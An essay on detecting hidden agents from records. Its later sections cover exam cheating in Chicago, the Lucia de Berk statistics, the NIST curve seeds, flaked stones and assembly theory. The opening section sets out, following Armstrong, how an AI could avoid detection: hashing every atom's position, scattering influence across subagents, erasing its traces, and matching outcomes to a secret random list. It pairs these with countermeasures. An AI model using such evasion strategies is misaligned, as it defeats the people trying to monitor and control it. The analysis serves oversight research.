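An agent that disguises its influence as a law of physics is severely limited in what it can do, because the laws of physics are short and apply the same way everywhere. If the agent wanted a wet summer in one valley, it would have to treat that valley differently, and people could notice the exception. It can stay hidden only if one general rule serves its purposes everywhere.

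Armstrong suggests that an AI could evade the test that looks for the most important part of the world by running a *cryptographic hash function* on the positions of all the atoms in the solar system and basing its behaviour on the result. A hash function turns any input into a short string of digits, and the slightest change to the input gives a completely different string. Every atom would then be very important, so the AI would no longer stand out.

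Armstrong's answer is to imagine the world without the AI. The atoms matter only because the AI is using them, so they would lose their importance if it were gone. An investigator who didn't know where the AI was could imagine removing each part of the world in turn. Removing one atom would leave the others as important as before, but removing the AI would make them all unimportant.

The trick would also be physically demanding, because the solar system contains about 10⁵⁷ atoms. If the AI recorded one bit from each and then simply erased those bits at room temperature, it would release at least as much heat as the sun gives off in 240 years. An ideal machine could avoid most of this heat by undoing each measurement while the atom was still in the same place, since the atom would serve as a second copy of the bit.

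The AI might instead create many independent subagents, so that importance is spread over many places. Armstrong suggests looking for strong importance in one place that later disperses. This is a good answer if the record goes back to when the AI was switched on. An investigator with only the later part of the record will see many small influences and no common origin.

A subagent is also very hard to define. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong asks whether the term covers a corporation, a seduced human, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that communicate occasionally. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer. The best definition Armstrong found is that subagents plan and react, so an event that should have had a huge influence has little, as when something diverts a meteor heading for Earth. An investigator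 could therefore look for big events with surprisingly small consequences. But Armstrong points out that the AI could design its subagents not to react in whatever way the definition specified.

In the same post, Armstrong suggests that an AI that wanted to be undetectable in the future would have a motive to erase all traces of itself, presumably including its subagents. He considers this probably the most promising way to control subagents. But anyone who later checked what the AI had done would be looking for evidence it had tried to destroy.

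An agent can't defeat the coin test just by splitting into subagents. If 27,000 subagents each bias one coin flip slightly towards heads, an investigator who pools the results has as much evidence as if one agent had biased 27,000 flips of a single coin by the same amount.

An agent can avoid detection by following a secret random list. Suppose it makes a random list of heads and tails, then forces every coin to land as listed. To anyone without the list, each flip has an even chance of being heads and is independent of the others. The total variation distance between these flips and fair ones is zero, so no test of the coins alone can reveal the agent. The evidence is the match between the coins and the list, and the agent can destroy the list. However, random-looking results serve few purposes. They can carry a coded message, but a car that looked like a random heap of atoms couldn't be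 driven.

### Defining the undetectable as non-agents

The same reader suggested defining undetectable agents as non-agents, which would make Shmi's claim about retrospective detection true by definition. Taken literally, this definition makes agency depend on the record. Whatever was pushing the coin would count as an agent after 100,000 flips but not after 1,000. A child who sorted pebbles into a row would no longer count as having been an agent once the tide had washed away the row and her footprints, even though the tide would not change how she had chosen the pebbles.

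A definition of agency that counts evidence anywhere in the complete state of the world, whether or not anyone can read it, has two problems. In a reversible world, every act makes a permanent difference to that state, so the definition would exclude hardly anything that acts. In the Game of Life, where the rules destroy information, a machine could pursue a goal for a million steps and then vanish without trace, and the definition would imply that it had never been an agent.

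The proposal is most reasonable for an agent whose effects look like a law of nature. If both explanations give the same probability to every record and every possible experimental result, no evidence could favour either, and it is hard to see how they would disagree. The watchman is different because an intruder would soon find out whether he was there.

An investigator who finds nothing can still report how strong an influence they would have detected. If 27,000 coin flips come out 50 per cent heads, an agent probably didn't raise the chance of heads by a full percentage point throughout. It could still have raised the chance by a tenth of a point, or fixed a single important toss.

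## How such inferences have fared on real records

Investigators have tried to infer hidden agency from exam papers, hospital rosters, cryptographic constants, broken stones and molecules. In some of these cases, later evidence showed whether they were right.

### Altered exam answers in Chicago

Around 2000, roughly 100,000 pupils in Chicago's public schools took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam, every spring. Low scores could put a school on probation or hold a pupil back a year, so some teachers had a motive to change wrong answers to right ones. Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated in *Rotten Apples* that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms each year.

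The record was the pupils' answer sheets. For the baseline, Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to give each answer to each question, using the pupil's past scores and social background. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, describe four signs that a class's answers didn't come from the pupils alone:

- Several pupils give an improbable block of identical answers to consecutive questions.
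- Answers agree unusually well across the whole class.
- Agreement is very high on a few questions and ordinary on the rest.
- Pupils get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

They ranked the classes on each sign, squared the ranks and added them up. Squaring gives extra weight to the most suspicious classes.

Suppose ten pupils in a class of 25 give the same answers to six consecutive questions in a 40-question test, and no pupil had more than a 40 per cent chance of giving any particular answer. The probability that ten particular pupils would all give one particular set of six answers is at most 0.4⁶⁰, or roughly 1 in 10²⁴. There are 3.3 million ways to choose the pupils, 35 places for the run of six questions to start and, with four options per question, 4,096 possible sets of answers. Multiplying by all three numbers still puts the probability of any such match in the class below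 one in a trillion.

This calculation treats the pupils as independent, but pupils with the same teacher have had the same lessons. A class that has just practised fractions may get the same run of fraction questions right. The fourth sign is less affected by this problem, because good teaching seldom makes pupils do better on hard questions than on easy ones. It was also by far the best predictor of cheating.

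Two other patterns supported the method. In the classes with the most suspicious answers, scores were far more likely to jump and then slump the following year, as they would if the pupils had never learned the material. Suspicious results also became more common when incentives changed, for example in the grades where Chicago stopped promoting pupils regardless of their scores. We would expect this from Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, since changing the answers now had a different effect.

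In spring 2002, the school system let Jacob and Levitt help choose 117 classrooms for a retest. Specially trained staff gave a different version of the exam three to four weeks after the original and guarded the answer sheets closely. The choice included 76 suspected classrooms and two control groups. One control group had large gains but no suspicious answers, and the other was random. A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year, and these were the changes on the retest:

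| Classrooms | Average change on the reading retest |
|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | −16.2 points |
| Suspicious answers only | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tips | −6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | Slight rise |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths together) | −2.3 |

The control groups make this convincing. They lost little, which suggests that the losses in classes with suspicious answers weren't just due to pupils trying less hard after staff told them the retest wouldn't affect them. In reading, the high-scoring control classes also didn't fall back towards the average, as classes with unusually high scores might have. The contrast was weaker in maths, where both groups with suspicious answers lost more than 10 points and the high-scoring controls lost 3.3.

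The result is less certain for any one classroom. The biggest fall in reading among the high-scoring controls was seven points. More than 80 per cent of the most suspicious classes fell further than that, but the others didn't. The school system therefore used the retests as grounds to investigate 29 classrooms, not as proof. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, later reported that six teachers had lost their jobs and three principals were reprimanded.

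The method also misses some cheats. None of the four classrooms in the anonymous tips would have qualified on its answer sheets, yet their scores fell too, although four classes are too few to prove much. A teacher who changes a few answers for each pupil, and different ones each time, leaves much less evidence.

### A nurse and 1 in 342 million

Jacob and Levitt knew that some teachers cheat, and roughly how many, but when Dutch prosecutors investigated the nurse Lucia de Berk in 2001, they didn't know whether a crime had occurred. In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) point out that such cases differ from most murder trials, where somebody has clearly killed the victim. They estimate that perhaps a dozen medical murderers are documented each year, among many millions of healthcare workers.

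The record was a list of shifts and "incidents", meaning occasions when a patient needed resuscitation. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, give these figures:

| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
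| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Henk Elffers, a law psychologist whom the prosecutor consulted as a statistician, took as his baseline that every incident was equally likely to fall in any shift on its ward. If a ward has N shifts and I incidents, and a nurse works S of the shifts, the probability that exactly L incidents fall in that nurse's shifts is

C(S, L) × C(N − S, I − L) ÷ C(N, I)

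where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. Elffers's calculation then went as follows:

1. At the children's hospital, the probability that all eight incidents fell in de Berk's shifts was 1 in 9 million. Since 27 nurses worked there and any of them might have attracted suspicion, he multiplied this by 27, which gives about 1 in 335,000.
2. On ward 41, the probability of at least one incident in her one shift was 1 in 73.
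3. On ward 42, the probability of at least five incidents in her 58 shifts was about 1 in 14.
4. Multiplying the three gives 1 in 342 million.

Multiplying the probabilities from separate wards is a mistake, because it makes a nurse look guiltier the more wards the nurse has worked on. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, imagine an innocent nurse who works on 100 wards and has an ordinary result on each, where a result at least that bad would occur by chance half the time. Multiplying those probabilities gives one in 2¹⁰⁰.

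R. A. Fisher's standard method corrects for this. If three independent tail areas have a product *t*, the probability of a product that small by chance is

*t* × (1 + L + L²/2), where L = −ln *t*

Combining Elffers's three values by Fisher's method gives about 1 in 1.6 million. *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) gives the result as 1 in 1,000, but those values don't produce that figure. Correcting only the arithmetic would still have left de Berk in serious trouble.

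The larger corrections to the statistical case against the nurse Lucia de Berk concern the data and the baseline. Meester and colleagues left out the cluster of incidents at the children's hospital because it had prompted the suspicion, and using it to test that suspicion would count the same evidence twice. They also corrected the number of her shifts on ward 41 from one to three. For the Red Cross wards alone, the probability of at least the observed number of incidents occurring in her shifts by chance is 0.022, or 1 in 45.

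Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong kept all the data but dropped the assumption that every nurse has the same rate of incidents. Nurses differ in how readily they call a doctor, for example, and some work more nights or weekends. Suppose their rates follow an exponential distribution, and let *m* be the average number of incidents for someone with de Berk's 201 shifts. Then

*m* = 201 × 27/1,734 ≈ 3.13

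P(at least *k* incidents) = (*m* ÷ (1 + *m*))ᵏ

For 14 incidents this gives 1 in 49.

| Calculation | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| Elffers multiplies the results for three wards | 1 in 342 million |
| All three wards pooled, with nurses alike | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Fisher's method, with nurses alike | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Nurses' rates differ, with all the data | 1 in 49 |
| Children's hospital left out, with nurses alike | 1 in 45 |

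The figure of 1 in 49 also depends mostly on how much innocent nurses' rates differ, which nobody had measured and the table of shifts doesn't show. The exponential distribution assumes they differ a lot. If we pick two nurses at random, one has at least twice the other's rate two times out of three. If the standard deviation of the rates were half the average instead of equal to it, a similar calculation would give about 1 in 700, and with no variation it would give about 1 in 183,000.

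The table was unreliable too. People who already suspected de Berk had compiled much of it, partly from memory. They left out events that they didn't consider unexplained, and some medical experts classified an incident as suspicious because she had been there. One incident that they first attributed to her had happened while she was on holiday. If investigators had overlooked four incidents in the 887 shifts that other nurses worked at the children's hospital, the figure of 1 in 9 million would become 1 in 30,000, and if they had overlooked eight, it would become 1 in 1,889.

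None of these figures is the probability that she was innocent. The econometrician Aart de Vos tried to calculate that by starting with odds of 1 in 100,000 that she was a murderer and multiplying by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. He used 1/2 because she never confessed, 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood, 7,000 for the incidents and 5 for a passage in her diary about giving in to a compulsion:

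(1/100,000) × 1/2 × 50 × 7,000 × 5 = 8.75

These odds put the probability of guilt at about 90 per cent. Meester and colleagues objected that such numbers could hardly be justified, and the result is sensitive to them. Leaving out the toxicology lowers the odds to 0.175 and the probability to 15 per cent.

In 2004, an appeal court convicted de Berk of seven murders and three attempted murders, and stated that no statistical calculation had played any part in the verdict. But it treated one or two deaths as proven by medical evidence and inferred the rest from her presence at so many incidents. Experts later discredited the toxicological evidence in the central case, so the inference to the other cases no longer held. At the retrial in 2010, the judges acquitted her, said that medical errors had shortened patients' lives, and praised the nurses, including de Berk, for trying to save them.

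### The seeds of the American elliptic curves

An apparent pattern led people to suspect an agent in de Berk's case, but people were suspicious of the American elliptic curves because they could see no pattern.

Many digital signatures rely on curves of the form

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*

where the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number. As Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains, almost any *b* should be secure as far as anyone knows, but somebody who knew of a rare weak type of curve could choose *b* to produce one.

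NIST, the US standards agency, published its curves in 2000. Its standard derived each *b* by hashing a 160-bit number called a *seed*. The hash prevents anyone from choosing *b* first and then finding a seed that produces it, but it doesn't prevent them from trying seeds until one gives a weak curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them, and many cryptographers came to distrust the NSA after it put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator.

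The seeds alone couldn't settle the question, because a seed kept after a trillion trials would look just as random as the first one to come up. Unless an investigator knew which curves were weak, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations was one. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who produced the seeds, remembered hashing a joke phrase. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), he thought it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People tried many such phrases without success.

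In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found that the NIST P-256 seed really came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from a computer's clock. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes the method. Claude guessed that the programmers had used a standard generator from the 1990s, and noticed that some related seeds had a zero at the start of every 32-bit block, which would happen by chance once in 5,810 cases. One common generator produces this pattern. It calculates each state from the previous one with a simple, reversible formula, so Claude could run it back to its starting value.

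The original program worked like this, according to Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*:

1. Start the generator with the current time in whole seconds.
2. Take the next 20 bytes of output as a candidate seed.
3. Hash the candidate and construct the curve.
4. If the curve doesn't meet the technical requirements, return to step 2.

The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was candidate 1,842 in a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, checked the claim by writing the program again. Anyone can repeat this check, which makes this the best-verified of the five cases.

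Coincidence isn't a serious possibility. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If we allow 10,000 candidates for each second, the generator could have produced about 2³⁹ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. A random seed would have about a one in 2¹²¹ chance of being among them.

By the standard of description length, then, the seeds are strikingly regular, and Dembski's filter would reject chance. But the regularity counts against the agent that people suspected, because it leaves so little room for choice. Someone who picks the best of *n* random candidates can't expect to do much better than log₂ *n* bits, since

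P(at least one of *n* candidates scores *m* bits or more) ≤ *n* × 2⁻ᵐ

If the NSA could have chosen any second in 1997 or 1998 (about 26 bits of freedom) and any of the first 16 usable candidates after it (another 4 bits), it would have had about 30 bits of freedom, or 2³⁰ candidates. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a hypothetical attack that would need a curve that takes about 2⁷⁰ tries to find. The probability of finding such a curve among 2³⁰ candidates is around 2⁻⁴⁰, or one in a trillion.

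Someone could try several simple methods of generating the seeds and publish only the most convenient one. If there were 1,000 equally natural methods, that choice would add 10 bits, and the total of 40 bits would still be far too low.

The program skipped about half of the usable seeds, including candidate 876 in the P-256 run, and nobody knows why. A choice between two usable candidates is worth one bit, so it could hardly have hidden anything. With 30 bits, or a choice among about a billion candidates, someone could still have found a curve with a weakness that affects one in a billion. Valsorda cites an argument by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that outside researchers would probably have noticed such a weakness by now.

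Somebody wrote the program and ran it, but the discovery makes it very unlikely that they selected the seeds for a hidden effect.

### Worked and broken stones

Archaeologists judge whether somebody broke a stone on purpose by comparing it with stones whose history they know.

When someone strikes flint near its edge, a flake comes off with a swelling below the point of impact, called a *bulb of percussion*, and ripples spreading from it. A falling rock can leave the same marks. In the late nineteenth century, collectors such as Benjamin Harrison in Kent gathered crudely chipped flints that they took for very early tools and called *eoliths*. In 1905 the French palaeontologist Marcellin Boule described very similar flints from a cement works near Mantes, where a machine had churned them with chalk and water.

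In 1939 Alfred Barnes proposed a statistical test for whether a collection of flaked stones was made by people, based on the angle between the struck surface and the scar the flake left. Toolmakers mostly work on edges sharper than a right angle, because flakes don't come off blunter edges easily, while natural knocks fall on a wider range of edges. Barnes suggested accepting a collection as human work only if no more than a quarter of the angles were 90 degrees or more.

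If natural breakage gives blunt angles half the time, a random sample of 100 stones would pass this test only about once in 3.5 million samples. But collectors don't usually pick up stones at random. If they keep only the sharp-edged ones, the collection will pass easily even if nature broke every stone in it. As with de Berk's incidents, people who already have an agent in mind are deciding what goes into the record.

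Stone tools can be hard to tell from naturally broken stones, as at the rock shelter of Pedra Furada in Brazil. Its excavators reported stone tools up to about 50,000 years old, much older than most accepted evidence of people in the Americas. David Meltzer, James Adovasio and Tom Dillehay argued in 1994 that cobbles falling from the cliff above could have broken in the same way. This is plausible because even a rare kind of break would happen many times if enough cobbles fell. If a million fell and one in 2,000 happened to resemble a tool, there would be 500 tool-like stones on the ground.

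*Wild monkeys flake stone tools* (2016), by Tomos Proffitt and colleagues, describes capuchin monkeys in the national park around Pedra Furada that pound one stone against another and sometimes lick the dust. The pounding knocks off sharp flakes, some with the bulbs and overlapping scars that archaeologists had associated with deliberate toolmaking, but the researchers never saw a monkey use a flake to cut anything. Agustín and Federico Agnolín have since offered a third explanation for the disputed tools at Pedra Furada, arguing that capuchins could have made them.

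Proffitt and colleagues reported a similar finding from Thailand in *Wild macaques challenge the origin of intentional tool production* (2023). Long-tailed macaques there crack oil-palm nuts between two stones. When they miss the nut, the stones strike each other and flakes break off. The researchers collected more than a thousand broken pieces and found that many fell within the range of the earliest known tools made by human ancestors.

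A monkey cracking a nut is an agent by most definitions, and it produces stone flakes without trying to. Someone who finds the flakes would be right to infer that an agent broke the stones, but wrong to infer that the agent wanted sharp edges.

Evidence of how a stone was worked is more informative than the shape of one flake. At Lokalalei in Kenya, archaeologists fitted flakes about 2.3 million years old back onto the stones they came from. The toolmakers had removed dozens of flakes from some stones while keeping an edge they could strike again. Falling rocks and stray blows are unlikely to do that, because each blow has to suit the shape the previous one left. Stone carried from far away and cut marks on nearby bones also suggest that somebody had a use for the flakes.

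### Molecules too complex for chance

All the tests so far compare a record with what particular people or animals do. *Assembly theory*, developed by the chemist Lee Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and their colleagues, is meant to let researchers recognise the products of life without knowing what that life is like.

In the theory, each object has an *assembly index*, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it when any part already built can be reused. The index applies to strings as well as molecules. Building BOAT from its letters takes three joins. A fourth join gives two BOATs, a fifth gives four, and a sixth gives eight. A seventh adds BOATBOAT to make Orgel's salt-like string of ten BOATs, which therefore has an index of 7. A 40-letter jumble with no repeated parts has an index of 39.

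Finding many identical copies of a complicated molecule suggests a process that makes them reliably. A high index isn't enough by itself, since any long jumble has one, and a single complicated molecule might be an accident.

In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (2021), Marshall and colleagues tested this in the laboratory. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules up and weighs the fragments. In about 100 small molecules, those with a higher assembly index tended to produce more distinct fragments, so the researchers could estimate the index without first identifying the molecule. They then measured mixtures that included bacteria, yeast, beer, rocks and meteorite extracts. NASA supplied some of the samples without revealing what they were. Only samples from living things or their products scored above about 15.

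Testing blind samples was a good precaution, but the threshold's reliability depends on how wide a range of lifeless samples supports it. If 30 kinds of lifeless material all score below 15, we can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 10 per cent of lifeless kinds would score 15 or higher.

In 2024, Robert Hazen and colleagues reported apparent exceptions among large clusters of metal and oxygen atoms that occur in minerals. Some of these clusters have calculated indices above 15, although no organism made them. Walker, Cronin and colleagues replied that the threshold applies to indices measured in the laboratory, not to ones calculated from a crystal's structure. The reply fits the 2021 experiments, which dealt with molecules that a mass spectrometer can isolate and break up. But it also narrows the claim, because a threshold that depends on the instrument and the type of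 chemistry is not a general law about what can form without life.

Another criticism came from Hector Zenil and colleagues, who argued that the assembly index is essentially a form of data compression, and that established compression algorithms separate the samples from the 2021 study at least as well. Christopher Kempes, Cronin, Walker and others answered that the index and the compression measures can rank the same objects differently, and that the index describes a physical process of construction. Both sides can be partly right, because two measures can differ mathematically and still perform equally well on a particular set of samples, and performance is what matters for detecting life.

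The dispute is therefore still about whether a threshold based on life on Earth and a limited set of lifeless materials would hold elsewhere. Testing it on a sample from life that began independently of ours would settle the question, but nobody has such a sample.

Even a perfect threshold wouldn't detect agents specifically. A complex molecule has the same index whether bacteria make it with machinery that natural selection has favoured or a chemist makes it on purpose.

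### What the investigators knew about the maker

Jacob and Levitt relied most heavily on knowledge of the agent. They knew what a dishonest teacher would want, what a teacher could do with a pencil and a rubber, and how common cheating was. They used this knowledge to decide where to look, and the retest showed that their choices were mostly right.

De Berk's investigators also had a particular agent in mind, but they had no good evidence of how a murderous nurse's shifts would differ from an unlucky nurse's. Their suspicions affected which incidents they counted, so having an agent in mind biased the record instead of helping them interpret it.

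In the case of the elliptic curves, people had mistaken beliefs about the maker. Because of Solinas's recollection, searchers spent years trying joke phrases. Knowledge of the software that programmers used in the 1990s solved the problem, and the answer could then be checked without trusting anyone's account of the NSA's motives.

Archaeologists rely on knowing how people make tools, and the flakes made by monkeys showed that they hadn't known enough about what else produces flakes. Assembly theory requires the fewest assumptions about the maker, but it still relies on knowing what lifeless chemistry can produce, and critics dispute that part of the theory.
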